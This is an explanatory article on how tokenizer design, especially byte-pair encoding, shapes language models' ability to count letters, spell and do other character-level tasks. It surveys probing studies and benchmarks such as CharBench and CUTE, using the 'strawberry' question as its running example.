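# How tokenizer design affects letter counting, spelling and other character-level tasks in language models

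## How text becomes tokens, and what a character-level task asks

A tokenizer splits text into pieces called tokens before a language model processes it, and joins tokens back into text when the model writes. A token may be a single byte, a letter, a fragment of a word, or a whole word with the space before it. Each token has a number in a fixed list called the vocabulary, and the model computes on these numbers rather than on letters.

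For most uses this makes little difference, but it matters when an answer depends on individual letters. The best-known case is the question "How many R's are in strawberry?" The answer is three, but chatbots so often replied "two" that by September 2024 the question had become a standard demonstration of what language models get wrong, according to *Strawberry tokenisation*. *LLMs Can't See Pixels or Characters* (Long, 2025) used the same question to argue that the model receives no letters to count. This is right about the input, but how much a model can learn about spelling in other ways is more disputed.

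Developers use chunks because single letters make text too long. A token covers about four characters on average, by Long's figure, so a model fed letters would have to process roughly four times as many units, and a model can take in only so many at once. Whole words keep the sequence short, but any word missing from the vocabulary has no representation. Machine translation had this problem in the 2010s, because vocabularies held 30,000 to 50,000 words and languages such as German form new compounds freely. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) proposed using fragments of words instead. It adapted byte-pair encoding (BPE) to find the fragments, and BPE is still the usual method.

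### Cleaning and splitting the text

Some tokenizers begin by rewriting the text, a step called normalisation. *The tokenization pipeline*, a page in Hugging Face's documentation, gives the example of a normaliser that strips accents, turning "Héllò hôw are ü?" into "Hello how are u?". The tokenizer of BERT, an early Google model, also puts everything into lower case. The model cannot recover what normalisation discards, so a model that uses BERT's tokenizer cannot distinguish "Strawberry" from "strawberry".

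Tokenizers for large text-generating models tend not to normalise their input. Llama's does no normalisation, according to Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025), and OpenAI's library, tiktoken, converts the string directly into bytes. So the strawberry question enters GPT-4o's tokenizer with its capital R and apostrophe intact.

Pre-tokenisation comes next. A hand-written rule splits the text into stretches, and no token may cross from one stretch into another. OpenAI's GPT-2 team added such a rule because unrestricted merging had filled the vocabulary with near-duplicates like "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?". Karpathy and Turgutlu (2025), in *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*, take the GPT-2 rule apart piece by piece. It groups letters with letters, digits with digits and punctuation with punctuation, allows one space to attach to the front of a group, and splits off English endings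 such as 's. The strawberry question falls into eight stretches under it:

"How", " many", " R", "'s", " are", " in", " strawberry", "?"

The stretches include the spaces inside the quotation marks. GPT-4o uses a later version of the rule, but its final tokens for this sentence break at the same eight places.

### Byte-pair encoding by hand

BPE was originally a file compression method. Training starts with text split into the smallest units, counts every pair of neighbouring units, replaces the most frequent pair with a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Sennrich and colleagues started from characters. GPT-2 and its successors start from the 256 possible bytes, which is equivalent for English letters because each is a single byte.

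Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* illustrates merging with a corpus of five distinct words: "hug" occurs 10 times, "pug" 5, "pun" 12, "bun" 4 and "hugs" 5. The corpus is 113 letters long, and the starting vocabulary is its seven distinct letters, b, g, h, n, p, s and u. The pair u+g occurs in "hug", "pug" and "hugs", a total of 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 times. This is the most frequent pair, ahead of p+u with 17, so the first merge creates the token "ug". The p in "pug" is now followed by "ug" instead of "u", so p+u drops from 17 to 12 and u+n becomes the most frequent pair.

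| Merge | Pair | Occurrences | New token | Corpus length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | | 113 |
| 1 | u + g | 20 | ug | 93 |
| 2 | u + n | 16 | un | 77 |
| 3 | h + ug | 15 | hug | 62 |
| 4 | p + un | 12 | pun | 50 |

After four merges, the two most common words, "pun" and "hug", are single tokens. The rarer words are still split, with "pug" as p + ug, "bun" as b + un, and "hugs" as hug + s. Each merge adds one entry to the vocabulary, which has grown from seven entries to eleven. The number of merges is the only setting the builder has to choose. To tokenize new text, the program applies the merges in the order it learned them, so "bug", which is not in the corpus, becomes b + ug.

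Real vocabularies come from running the same loop for much longer. In Karpathy and Turgutlu's demonstration, twenty merges shrink a blog post from 24,000 bytes to about 19,000 tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries, and the one GPT-4o uses, which OpenAI calls o200k_base, has 200,019, according to *Reverse Engineering the GPT-5 Tokenizer*. Even a large vocabulary contains only a minority of dictionary words as single tokens. *The difference between tokens and words* (2025) describes feeding an American English word list, one word at a time, to an OpenAI tokenizer with about 100,000 entries, which encoded 6,015 of the words as one token.

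Tokenizers are built to compress text. Pickled ML's *Finding Optimal Tokenizers* (2026) describes the goal as finding a vocabulary of a given size that encodes the data in as few tokens as possible. This goal doesn't take spelling into account. The builder fixes the vocabulary before the model's training begins, so the model has to use whatever pieces the merging produced.

### From numbers to embeddings

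Each token's number replaces it. *LLMs Can't See Pixels or Characters* has the actual output of GPT-4o's tokenizer for the strawberry question:

| How | ␣many | ␣R | 's | ␣are | ␣in | ␣strawberry | ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5299 | 1991 | 460 | 885 | 553 | 306 | 101830 | 30 |

(The mark ␣ stands for a space.) The ten letters of "strawberry", and the space before them, have become the single integer 101830.

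That holds for the word in mid-sentence, where it follows a space. At the start of a message, with no space in front, the same word is a different string and gets different tokens. *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024) reports that GPT-4's tokenizer then splits it into "str", "aw" and "berry" (token numbers 496, 675 and 15717). According to Inference Engineering's *Tokens*, the tokenizer of Qwen3.6, a Chinese open-weight model, also produces one token with the space and the same three pieces without it. The likely reason is frequency, since a word in ordinary prose nearly always follows a space.

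Token numbers are labels, and most don't encode spelling. In Karpathy and Turgutlu's implementation, each merged token gets the next free integer, so its number reflects only the order of the merges. Single characters are a small exception. In OpenAI's tokenizers, a printable character's number is its ASCII code minus 33, so the question mark, code 63, is number 30. No such rule connects 101830 to the letters in "strawberry". The string " the" is 262 in GPT-2's tokenizer and 290 in GPT-5's.

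The model first uses each number as an index into a table with one row per vocabulary entry. The row is a long list of adjustable numbers, called the token's embedding, and it is all that the rest of the network receives about that token. The rows hold no information at first. During training, the model predicts the next token in a lot of text, and after each error the training procedure adjusts the rows involved so that the prediction would have been slightly better. The row for " strawberry" therefore comes to reflect the words that often appear near it in text, such as "jam", "fields", "cream" and the names of other fruit.

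A token's number does not indicate its letters. Training shapes the token's embedding row through the contexts in which the token appears, so the row contains information about spelling only if spelling helped predict some of the training text.

In the strawberry question, the letter the user asks about is encoded as token 460, " R", a capital with a space before it. The r's to be counted are lower-case and are part of token 101830. The model has to have learned that token 460 and a lower-case r are the same letter for this purpose, and that token 101830 contains three of them.

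### Tasks that turn on letters

A character-level task has an answer that depends on individual letters. Researchers have built several test sets for such tasks, and the sets overlap heavily. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) uses two kinds of counting and two kinds of locating. *EXECUTE* (2025) extends CUTE, an earlier English benchmark, to more languages, and its tasks include spelling, insertion and deletion. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) uses counting, finding the letter at a given position, and reversal. Nearly all the examples below come from these three papers.

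| Task | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Spell | Spell out "there" | t h e r e |
| Count a letter | How many times does "s" appear in "mississippi"? | 4 |
| Count distinct letters | How many different letters are in "balloon"? | 5 |
| Find the nth letter | What is the third letter of "strawberry"? | r |
| Locate a letter | Where is the last "n" in "cinnamon", counting from 0? | 7 |
| Reverse | Write "cat" backwards | tac |
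| Insert | Add "b" after every "e" in "there" | thebreb |
| Delete | Delete every "e" in "there" | thr |

*SyntaxBench* (2026) goes further, with palindromes and with edit distance, the number of single-letter changes that separate two strings.

Counting the s's in "mississippi" requires information about which letters the word contains and how often, but not their order. Locating, reversing and inserting letters require the order too. Uzan and Pinter distinguish occurrence information from positional information, and a model can have the first without the second.

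Many of these tasks can also be done with words instead of letters, and comparing the two versions helps show which difficulties are specific to letters. *Large Language Models Lack Understanding of Character Composition of Words* (2024) paired each letter task with the same task on words: inserting a word into a sentence, deleting a word, and counting how often a word occurs. Common words are mostly single tokens, so the input already contains the units to be counted. The language models in that study, all from 2024 or earlier, got 91 to 98 percent of the word counts right and 51 to 63 percent of the letter counts.

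### Counting takes two steps

To count the r's in "strawberry", a model that receives the word as token 101830 must first recall its spelling, because the letters are not in the input. It must then count the r's, which is the only step for a person who can see the word. Either step can fail while the other works. A model may spell the word correctly when asked to, yet give the wrong count when asked directly for the number.

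The other tasks also start by identifying the letters in a word. Spelling requires only this step. Finding the nth letter also requires tracking position, reversal requires reordering the letters, and insertion and deletion require editing them and then writing the result as a word.

Spelling a word and counting its letters are separate steps, which can be seen when a model is told to write them out. A commenter under *LLMs Can't See Pixels or Characters* told GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model at the time, to write "strawberry" one letter per line while keeping a running count of r's. It put the note "1st R" one line late, next to the A, but finished with the correct total of three. Once the letters are in the model's own output, they are separate tokens that it can count. Models now routinely write out their reasoning this way, and errors have shrunk as the practice has spread. In *SyntaxBench*,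 a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model in its reasoning mode counted letters in 200 English test items with a median error of zero and a mean error of 0.03.

A model can bypass the two steps if it has memorised the answer, which is plausible for a question as widely discussed as this one. Long first wrote that memorising the count for token 101830 was the only way to get it right. He later withdrew that as too strong, saying that various memorised facts would do but that the model cannot count the characters in its input. The same commenter objected that a person who hears the word "strawberry" doesn't see its letters either, yet can still spell it and count them. Long agreed that knowledge of spelling makes this possible, but said his point was that a model working on tokens needs that knowledge, while a model working on characters would find the task trivial. Both positions make letter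 counting depend on what the model has learned about its tokens.

A chatbot can avoid both steps by writing and running a line of Python that lower-cases the word and counts the r's, because the program works on actual characters. *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* points out that the user may have to know to ask for this.

### Where the tokenizer's builder has a choice

Four design choices affect how hard the first step is. A larger vocabulary allows more merges, so a typical token contains more letters. The treatment of capitals determines whether "strawberry" and "STRAWBERRY" become unrelated tokens or share the same lower-case tokens, with a special token marking the capitals. The treatment of word boundaries determines whether the space is attached to the word, as in " strawberry", or represented by a separate marker, so that the word has the same tokens wherever it occurs. The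 handling of bytes matters for characters with no vocabulary entry of their own, which the tokenizer may split into several bytes. This is rare in English but a much greater concern in Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

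## How a model learns which letters a token contains

Large models learn to spell even though their input does not contain the letters of a token. In *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*, Liu, Garrette and colleagues (2022) asked language models to write out words with a space between the letters. After seeing 20 examples, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, spelled at least 99 percent of English words correctly, including rare ones. A version with 8 billion parameters spelled 62 to 84 percent correctly, depending on how common the words were. The larger model reached only 89 percent in Arabic and 63 percent in Thai.

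*The “spelling miracle”*, a post on the LessWrong forum, uses a thought experiment to show why GPT-3's ability to spell is surprising. A person sits in a room with unlimited time and a vast library of English text in which GPT-3's token numbers have replaced all the words. Given 9891, the number for " cheese", the person must produce 34, 12, 39, 12, 36, 12, 36, 12, 50, 12, 36, which stands for C-H-E-E-S-E. Unlike GPT-3 before training, the person already knows English and what spelling is. GPT-3 still spelled about 85 percent of the tokens correctly in a test covering about 60 percent of its vocabulary.

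### Looking for letters inside the embeddings

To look for spelling information inside a model, researchers freeze the model and train a small separate classifier, called a probe, to predict a property such as "contains an r" from the model's internal numbers alone. If the probe works on tokens it wasn't trained on, those numbers carry information about the property, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason, for instance by spelling "dogs" correctly because it trained on "dog".

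Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, trained a probe to spell a token letter by letter from its embedding. They trained it on 32,000 tokens and tested it on 1,000 others. It spelled 31.8 percent of the test tokens exactly for RoBERTa-Large, a model of the BERT family, and 32.9 percent for GPT-2 Medium. With random numbers in place of the embeddings, it spelled none. When Itzhak and Levy removed training tokens that closely resembled the test tokens, the scores fell to 18.2 and 17.9 percent, so nearly half of the probe's correct spellings may have depended on similar tokens in its training data.

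Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it?*, set the easier task of telling whether a given token contains a given letter. They trained a probe for each letter of the alphabet and balanced the data so that guessing would score about 50. Probes on GPT-J, an open model from 2021, scored highest, at 93.7. Rare letters such as q and z were the easiest to detect and vowels the hardest.

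That number was too high. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, found that it came from the letter z alone, and measured 88.0 percent accuracy for GPT-J over all letters. They also found that token length inflated the scores, because longer tokens are more likely to contain any particular letter and embeddings carry information about length. After they matched the lengths of tokens with and without the letter, GPT-J scored 84.0 percent and GPT-2 scored 75.5 percent. These scores are still far above chance, so the basic result of 2022 holds.

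### What in the text gives spelling away

The most obvious source is text that spells words out. Liu and colleagues suggest words written with dashes or spaces between the letters, along with pronunciation guides, typos and alphabetical lists. The LessWrong post sketches how a model might combine such clues. A few documents might contain lines like "albatross a l b a t r o s s". If the model has learned to spell "the" from such lines, and "this" often appears shortly after "the" in alphabetical lists, it could infer that "this" probably begins with t and that its second letter is probably h or a later letter. Rhymes would give clues to endings, though sometimes misleading ones, as when "complete" rhymes with "beat".

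The errors partly fit this picture. GPT-3 tended to get the beginnings and ends of words right, and its misspellings often matched the sound, such as NICKSON for "Nixon". But Kaushal and Mahowald found little evidence that models learn spelling mainly from alphabetical lists. If they did, probes should detect the first letter clearly better than later ones, but in GPT-J they detected 95.2 percent of first letters and 94.5 percent of second letters.

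Explicit spellings are also limited because each one mainly teaches the model about the tokens it contains. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned T5, an older Google model, on a list of spelled-out words and tested it on different words. The largest version's accuracy rose from 65 to 90 percent on rare words, but only from 66 to 68 percent on the most common words. Rare words consist of several tokens that recur in other words, so the model can learn to spell those tokens from the list. Common words are mostly single tokens, and the list doesn't teach the spelling of tokens it leaves out.

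Grammar gives a model weaker clues about spelling. About 12 percent of American English words contain a y, but 85 percent of adverbs do, so a model that has learned which tokens are adverbs can guess that they probably contain a y. Models seem to use such guesses. When Liu and colleagues had image generators built on T5 draw signs showing irregular verbs, 11 percent of the images had a false -ed ending, such as "fighted" for "fought". To test how well grammar alone predicts spelling, Kaushal and Mahowald gave a probe only the part of speech and the type of name. It scored at most 61, well below a probe given the embeddings.

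Their other proposal is less obvious. The same word reaches the model in many different cuts, because its ending and any typing errors change its tokens, just as the space before "strawberry" does. Their example uses the tokenizer of the GPT models:

| String | Tokens |
|---|---|
| ␣dictionary | ␣dictionary |
| dictionary | d + ictionary |
| ␣dictionaries | ␣diction + aries |
| dictionaries | d + iction + aries |
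| dicionary (a typo) | d + icion + ary |

All five strings appear in similar contexts, so a model predicts text better if it treats them as related. It could learn each link separately, but learning spelling is more general because it also covers tokenisations that were not in its training data. Kaushal and Mahowald searched 250 gigabytes of GPT-J's training text for 466 common long words and found an average of 213 different tokenisations per word. Capitals and context accounted for about 13 of these, and most of the rest probably came from misspellings and variants.

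They tested the idea on simple word embeddings, which take much less computation to train than a language model. In the training text, they gave a fraction of the words a random alternative split, so that "schematics" might become "schema" + "tics" instead of the usual "sche" + "mat" + "ics". The letter probe scored 63.2 with no random splits and 66.0 with 5 percent. With 50 percent it fell to 62.3, presumably because each token then appeared too rarely in a small corpus. The gain is small, but it held up across repeated runs. *StochasTok* (2025) applies the idea to language models to improve their understanding of what tokens contain.

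### Separating the sources

Each of these sources is plausible, and ordinary text contains all of them. Sato and Sasano separated them by altering the training text and the tokenizer. They trained nanoGPT, a small model similar to GPT-2, on about 13 billion tokens of web text, then ran the probe for whether a token contains a given letter on its embeddings, with token lengths matched.

The researchers trained models on two scrambled versions of the text, each once with BPE tokens and once with whole words as tokens. In the first version, they replaced each vocabulary entry with a fixed random string, so "she" always became "wij". The sentences kept their structure, but words with similar meanings no longer had similar spellings. In the second, they replaced every letter with a random one, so "she" came out differently each time and only the spaces and capitalization stayed the same.

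| Training text | BPE tokens | Whole words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 66.7 | 61.2 |
| Fixed random string for each vocabulary entry | 53.8 | 50.0 |
| Random letters throughout | 58.2 | 50.0 |

(Accuracy in percent; chance is 50.)

The 58.2 figure is surprising because random letters have no grammar or meaning. The information must therefore come from the tokenizer. Sato and Sasano's explanation is that the order of the merges determines where the tokenizer splits the text. In their example, the string "abcd" follows a space. A tokenizer that merges b+c before c+d splits it into " a" and "bcd", while one that merges c+d first splits it into " ab" and "cd". Pairs of letters that merge late are therefore more likely to be split between two tokens, and a count over the tokenized text confirmed this. A model that learns which tokens tend to follow others also indirectly learns some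 information about the letters near the splits.

To check this, they built a tokenizer whose vocabulary was every string of one to three letters, with and without a leading space, and wrote its merge rules themselves. After the model was trained on random letters, its embeddings reached 62.4 percent accuracy. When they replaced every token in the tokenized text with a random one of the same length, destroying the patterns left by the merges, accuracy dropped to 50.1 percent.

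The other effect of cutting words up comes from spelling constraints. English rarely starts a word with "ck", and "tch" follows short vowels, so the letters at the end of one token limit what the next can be. Sato and Sasano measured this with a tokenizer that ignores BPE and cuts every word into three-letter pieces: "enterprise" becomes " ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". Probes scored 80.3 percent on tokens from inside words and 50.1 percent, about chance, on tokens that begin a word. Sato and Sasano explain the gap by noting that a word's first token has no earlier token to constrain it. But the first token does constrain the one after it, so it is odd that accuracy fell all the way to chance.

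Meaning and grammar contributed less. Some groups of letters go with a meaning, as "sl" does in "slip", "slide" and "slope", which could help a probe. With whole words as tokens, baseline accuracy was 61.2 percent. It fell by 3.9 points when the probe's training and test words no longer shared the letter before the target letter, and by 3.4 points when they no longer shared the letter after it. Removing inflections such as -s and -ed from the training text lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, and removing endings such as -ly as well lowered it by 3.9.

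The 30-point gap for spelling constraints comes from tokens of at most three letters, which are the easiest to probe, so it does not show that these constraints matter ten times as much as grammar. In ordinary training, nanoGPT scored 80.4 percent on tokens that short and 62.3 percent on tokens of seven letters or more. Sato and Sasano also did not remove word lists or spelled-out words from the web text, so the effect of the most obvious source of letter knowledge remains unmeasured. The experiment covers only the letters detectable in a small English model's embeddings, where even the best score was 66.7 percent, and it cannot explain how PaLM spells 99 percent of words.

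### Where the rest of the spelling appears

The model starts with each token's embedding, and a stack of layers then updates that list of numbers, partly by copying in information from earlier positions, a step called attention. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, probed these layers in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Amber 6.7B. They tested only lowercase words of at least five letters that are a single token. A word split into "token" and "s" would have revealed its last letter.

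Given a few examples, Llama 3 spelled 94.4 percent of its tokens correctly, compared with 58.9 percent for Amber. All four models got the first letter right more than 94 percent of the time. Accuracy was lower for later letters but still above 70 percent at the fifth.

Hiraoka and Inui then trained a separate probe for each of the first five letter positions. Each probe took a token's embedding and gave a probability for each of the 26 letters. In Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2.5, the probes identified the first letter of over 80 percent of tokens, but their accuracy fell steadily for later letters. The models' own spelling accuracy fell much more slowly, so they must get the later letters from something other than a simple reading of the embedding. Amber's embeddings contained little information even about the first letter. Amber has the smallest vocabulary of the four, and vocabulary size may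 affect when letter knowledge appears in training, but one model is not enough evidence to establish that.

Hiraoka and Inui then probed the models layer by layer. To look for the third letter of "token", they gave the model the examples, the word and the letters "t o", and probed the numbers at the last position, where the model was about to write "k". In most of the models, the probes could partly detect the letter in the early layers and less so in the middle ones. Accuracy then jumped at what Hiraoka and Inui call the breakthrough layer, which in Llama 3 is a little less than halfway up. Near the top, the probes were almost perfect in three of the models. In those three, the breakthrough came at the layer where attention to the word being spelled was strongest. This suggests that at this layer the model fetches information about the letter from the word's position.

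But part of the contrast with the embeddings comes from the set-up, which gave the probes in the upper layers two advantages that the embedding probes lacked. The upper-layer probes read the position from which the model is about to output the letter, so near the top they are partly reading the model's answer. The letters already written also help, since few words that begin "to" continue with a z.

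Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, dealt with this problem by comparing two kinds of prompt in 16 open models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The first was a neutral sentence, such as 'The word "cat" appears in this sentence.' The second prompted the model for a property of the word, such as 'The last letter of the word "cat" is'. They probed the word's own tokens in the first and the final position, where the answer should come, in the second. They counted only accuracy above that of simple predictors that used only facts such as the word's length.

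In all 16 models, the word's own tokens carried information about its first letter, its last letter and its most frequent letter, even without any request for it. Roughly 70 percent of this information was already in the embeddings. That seems to contradict Hiraoka and Inui, who found little beyond the first letter. Some of the difference arises because the 70 percent is a share of what the probes could detect at the word, which was far from a full spelling. Acharya and colleagues also included words of several tokens, and they warn that the same final token could appear in both training and test words, so a probe trained on words ending in the token "ing" could predict the final g in other such words without detecting any spelling information.

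Asking about the word added a signal that appeared in the second half of the layers and grew with model size. The information at the word itself did not grow reliably with size. The smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, had less information about the last letter at the answer position (26 points above the floor) than at the word (31 points), while Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, had more at the answer position (43 points) than at the word (34 points). Word length was barely detectable at the word but became detectable at the answer position once the prompt asked for it.

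In 2021 and 2022, researchers probed only embeddings and found that larger models' embeddings held more spelling information. In the newer models, most of the improvement with size comes after the embedding, when a prompt calls for that information. Acharya and colleagues leave open whether the late layers compute something new, combine information from several tokens, or only put existing information in a form that a simple probe can read. Their probes also cannot show that the models use the information the probes detect.

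### Why spelling does not carry over to other tasks

Models that can spell a word often fail at other tasks involving its letters, although being able to spell it should in principle be enough. *CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024) tested models of 7 to 132 billion parameters on common words. Most spelled the words very well but did much worse when asked whether a word contained a particular letter, although they could say whether a sentence contained a particular word. Inserting a letter after every occurrence of another letter was harder still. On that task, the 104-billion-parameter Command-R+ scored 72.8 points lower than on the equivalent task with words.

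*Byte Language Models* (2026) ran the same benchmark on five newly trained models of increasing size that read ordinary tokens:

| Task | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Spell a word | 51.7 | 81.8 |
| Spell a random string | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Say whether a word contains a letter | 67.2 | 78.6 |
| Delete a letter | 24.1 | 41.1 |
| Insert a letter | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Swap two letters | 4.0 | 18.0 |

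(Percent correct. Guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions in the third row right.)

Random strings are easier for a model to spell than real words because few long tokens match them, so the tokenizer splits them into small pieces, often single letters, that the model only has to copy. Comparable models that read bytes scored 99 percent or more on all six tasks.

Hiraoka and Inui conclude that models learn spelling out as a separate task, and that it does not give them general access to letters. They did not test reversal or insertion, but their account would help explain why those tasks are hard. Spelled-out words in training text run forwards. At each step the model needs only the next letter, and the letters already written narrow the choice. Reversing "token" means starting with the n, with no earlier letters to help, and Hiraoka and Inui found that later letters are the hardest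 to recover from the embedding. Insertion is also hard because the output is a string like "thebreb" that the model has probably never written. Edman and colleagues similarly suspected that spelling, unlike the other tasks, resembles text that models see in training.

An experiment by Acharya and colleagues supports the idea that this access depends on the task. They probed for a word's last letter while the prompt asked about some other property of its letters. Those questions hardly made the last letter easier to detect, which suggests that asking about letters does not make the whole spelling available. About 70 percent of the gain in detection appeared only when the prompt asked for the last letter itself, while asking about another property contributed 8 percent. The most frequent letter was an exception, with other letter questions producing 38 percent of its gain.

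As with counting, a model can write the word out forwards first so that it doesn't have to recall the spelling backwards. Without that step, a model needs practice on each kind of edit. Edman and colleagues expected fine-tuning on their tasks to raise every model's score.

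## Why models miscount letters

A model that answers "two" when asked how many r's are in "strawberry" has failed either to recall the spelling or to count the r's, and the answer alone isn't enough to tell which. If the problem is that tokens hide their letters, accuracy should depend on where the tokenizer splits a word, and giving every letter its own token should fix the problem. If the problem is counting, accuracy should fall as the number of letters to count rises, and errors should persist even when every letter is visible. Some researchers call tokenization crucial, while others call it a minor factor.

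### One word, from tokens and from letters

GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry" when no space precedes the word (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024, *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*). To answer straight away, a model must have learned how many r's each piece contains, since the input doesn't include those counts, and then add 0 + 1 + 2. A model that has learned that "berry" contains an r, but not that it contains two, would compute 0 + 1 + 1 and give the well-known wrong answer of two. In mid-sentence, the whole word is one token, so the model has no separate counts to add.

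If the model first writes the word out letter by letter, it can keep a running count:

| Letter | s | t | r | a | w | b | e | r | r | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r's so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Each column takes one comparison and at most one addition, and the previous total is already written down. Written reasoning lets the model use the order of the letters in a token, which large models have mostly learned, instead of the number of r's, which training text rarely states. It also breaks the tally into small steps, but it gives the model no new information about the word. The procedure can still fail if the model drops a letter while spelling or gives a final answer that contradicts its count.

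### What the errors depend on

*CharBench* (AAAI 2026) is the largest study of which words models get wrong. Uzan and Pinter drew 175,000 strings of four to ten characters from a general text collection and used them to ask seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, four kinds of question. The models had to answer with only the final number, so they could not spell the word out first.

| Model | Count a letter | Count distinct letters | Find first position | Find last position |
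|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89 | 66 | 65 | 63 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83 | 47 | 43 | 27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81 | 45 | 54 | 41 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79 | 52 | 29 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75 | 57 | 58 | 39 |
| Mistral 7B | 72 | 31 | 21 | 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62 | 43 | 34 | 21 |
| Average | 77 | 48 | 44 | 32 |

(Percent correct.)

Questions like "How many r's are in strawberry?" were the easiest of the four types. Uzan and Pinter then correlated right and wrong answers with properties of each word. In the table below, 0 means no relation, and a negative number means accuracy falls as the property grows.

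| Property | Count a letter, all models | Count a letter, GPT-4o | Find last position, all models | Find last position, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer (the count or the position) | −0.31 | −0.34 | 0.07 | −0.13 |
| Length of the word | −0.21 | −0.10 | −0.19 | −0.18 |
| Number of tokens | −0.05 | 0.01 | −0.04 | 0.02 |
| Letters per token | −0.14 | −0.08 | −0.13 | −0.19 |
| Length of the token holding the letter | – | – | −0.15 | −0.26 |

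Whether a model counts a letter correctly depends mostly on how many times the letter occurs, and hardly at all on the number of tokens. The models may lose track while adding, or they may guess low. They tended to undercount, and most letters in a short word occur only once, so a low guess is usually right however the tokenizer splits the word, and wrong when the letter occurs two or three times. The correlation fits both explanations equally well.

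Such a guess is less useful for finding a letter's position. To find the last n in "cinnamon", a model has to locate the n within its token and add the lengths of any earlier tokens. If one token covers the whole word, the model must have learned that n is its eighth letter. If the word is split into two four-letter tokens, the n is the fourth letter of the second token. A longer token has more places where the letter could be, and in section two's probes, later letters were harder to recover from an embedding than early ones. This fits GPT-4o's results, where the length of the token containing the letter was the strongest correlate for both first and last positions.

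The effect does not hold for every model. Averaged over all seven, accuracy in finding the first position correlated more strongly with the position itself (−0.31) than with the token's length (−0.23). Three of the weaker models found the last position more often when the letter was near the end of the word, which would happen if they tended to guess late positions. The effect is also modest where it appears, since a correlation of −0.26 accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in whether answers were right.

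Fu and colleagues had reached a stronger conclusion a year earlier, after asking eight models to count every letter in each of 10,000 words. The prompt included the correct counts for "strawberry" as its example. Most models got more than half the words wrong, and the best, GPT-4o, got 17 percent wrong. Errors correlated much more strongly with the number of repeated letters (0.45 to 0.72) than with the number of tokens (0.14 to 0.30), and had almost no relation to how common a word was. The models seldom listed a letter that was not in the word.

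In the study's most targeted test, Fu and colleagues considered only letters that occur exactly twice. The error rates were similar whether both copies fell in the same token or in different ones, and they concluded that tokenisation is not the main problem.

That claim is stronger than the test supports. In both cases the letters usually sit inside tokens of several letters. The test therefore shows that models do no worse when two r's share a token than when they are in different tokens, but not how the models would do if each r were its own token. Recognising that "berry" contains an r also takes less information than knowing that it contains two.

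### Cutting the same string differently

In *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, Zhang, Cao and You (2024) gave letters their own tokens by changing the string instead of the tokenizer. They asked models to count the a's and b's in random strings of those letters. Without separators, the tokenizer splits such a string into tokens of about two to four letters. With a space or a comma between the letters, each letter gets its own token, though the token often includes the separator. With each letter in quotation marks and a comma after it, the letter is a token by itself. The models had no access to tools. GPT-4o mini answered directly in half of the runs and followed instructions to write the running count at each step in the other half.

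| How the string is written | 10–20 letters, direct answer | 10–20 letters, written steps | 30–40 letters, direct answer | 30–40 letters, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | 30.1 | 45.7 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| Spaces | 46.2 | 58.4 | 7.5 | 10.9 |
| Commas | 56.0 | 55.4 | 10.2 | 28.1 |
| Quotation marks and commas | 50.7 | 96.8 | 7.9 | 56.1 |

(Percent of 1,000 strings for which GPT-4o mini counted the a's correctly.)

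Among the older studies, this one separates the two causes most clearly, and it finds that both contribute. On the shorter strings, separating the letters raised the accuracy of direct answers by about 21 points, and having the model write out its steps on the unseparated string raised it by about 16. Doing both raised it by 67. On the longer strings, neither change helped alone. Accuracy was 7.9 percent with separate letters but no steps, and 2.0 percent with steps but no separate letters. Even when the letters are separate, a model can't total thirty of them in one go, and counting step by step goes wrong if the model can't identify the letters it is counting.

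Written steps failed on the solid strings, which is odd because a model could in principle copy the string out letter by letter and then count. A likely reason is that a long run of a's and b's has no distinctive parts to help the model keep its place. Real words make this easier.

Zhang and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet only with written steps. It did much better and showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. On strings of 30 to 40 letters, it counted the a's correctly 50.6 percent of the time when the strings were solid, 91.4 percent with commas and 87.3 percent with quotation marks. The quotation marks made its written steps longer, which may be why it scored a few points lower with them than with commas. GPT-4o mini's errors on solid strings were all undercounts, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to overcount, as *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) reports from similar tests.

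GPT-4o mini also counted rare letters more accurately than common ones, and hidden letters can't explain the difference. In strings of 80 to 100 letters drawn from z, b, r and e, with every letter in its own token, it counted z's correctly 61.6 percent of the time and e's 51.9 percent. It was more accurate on rare letters in the other formats too. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the embeddings of common letters carry more unrelated information, which would make them harder to match.

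Other attempts to expose the letters have been less successful. In *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024), Xu and Ma altered words by inserting, deleting, swapping or shuffling letters, which also changes the tokens. No alteration helped every model they studied, and they recommended reasoning before answering. Uzan and Pinter object to the whole approach because added characters lengthen the input and make it unlike a model's training text, so a change in the score may have little to do with tokens. They therefore left their strings unaltered and settled for correlations.

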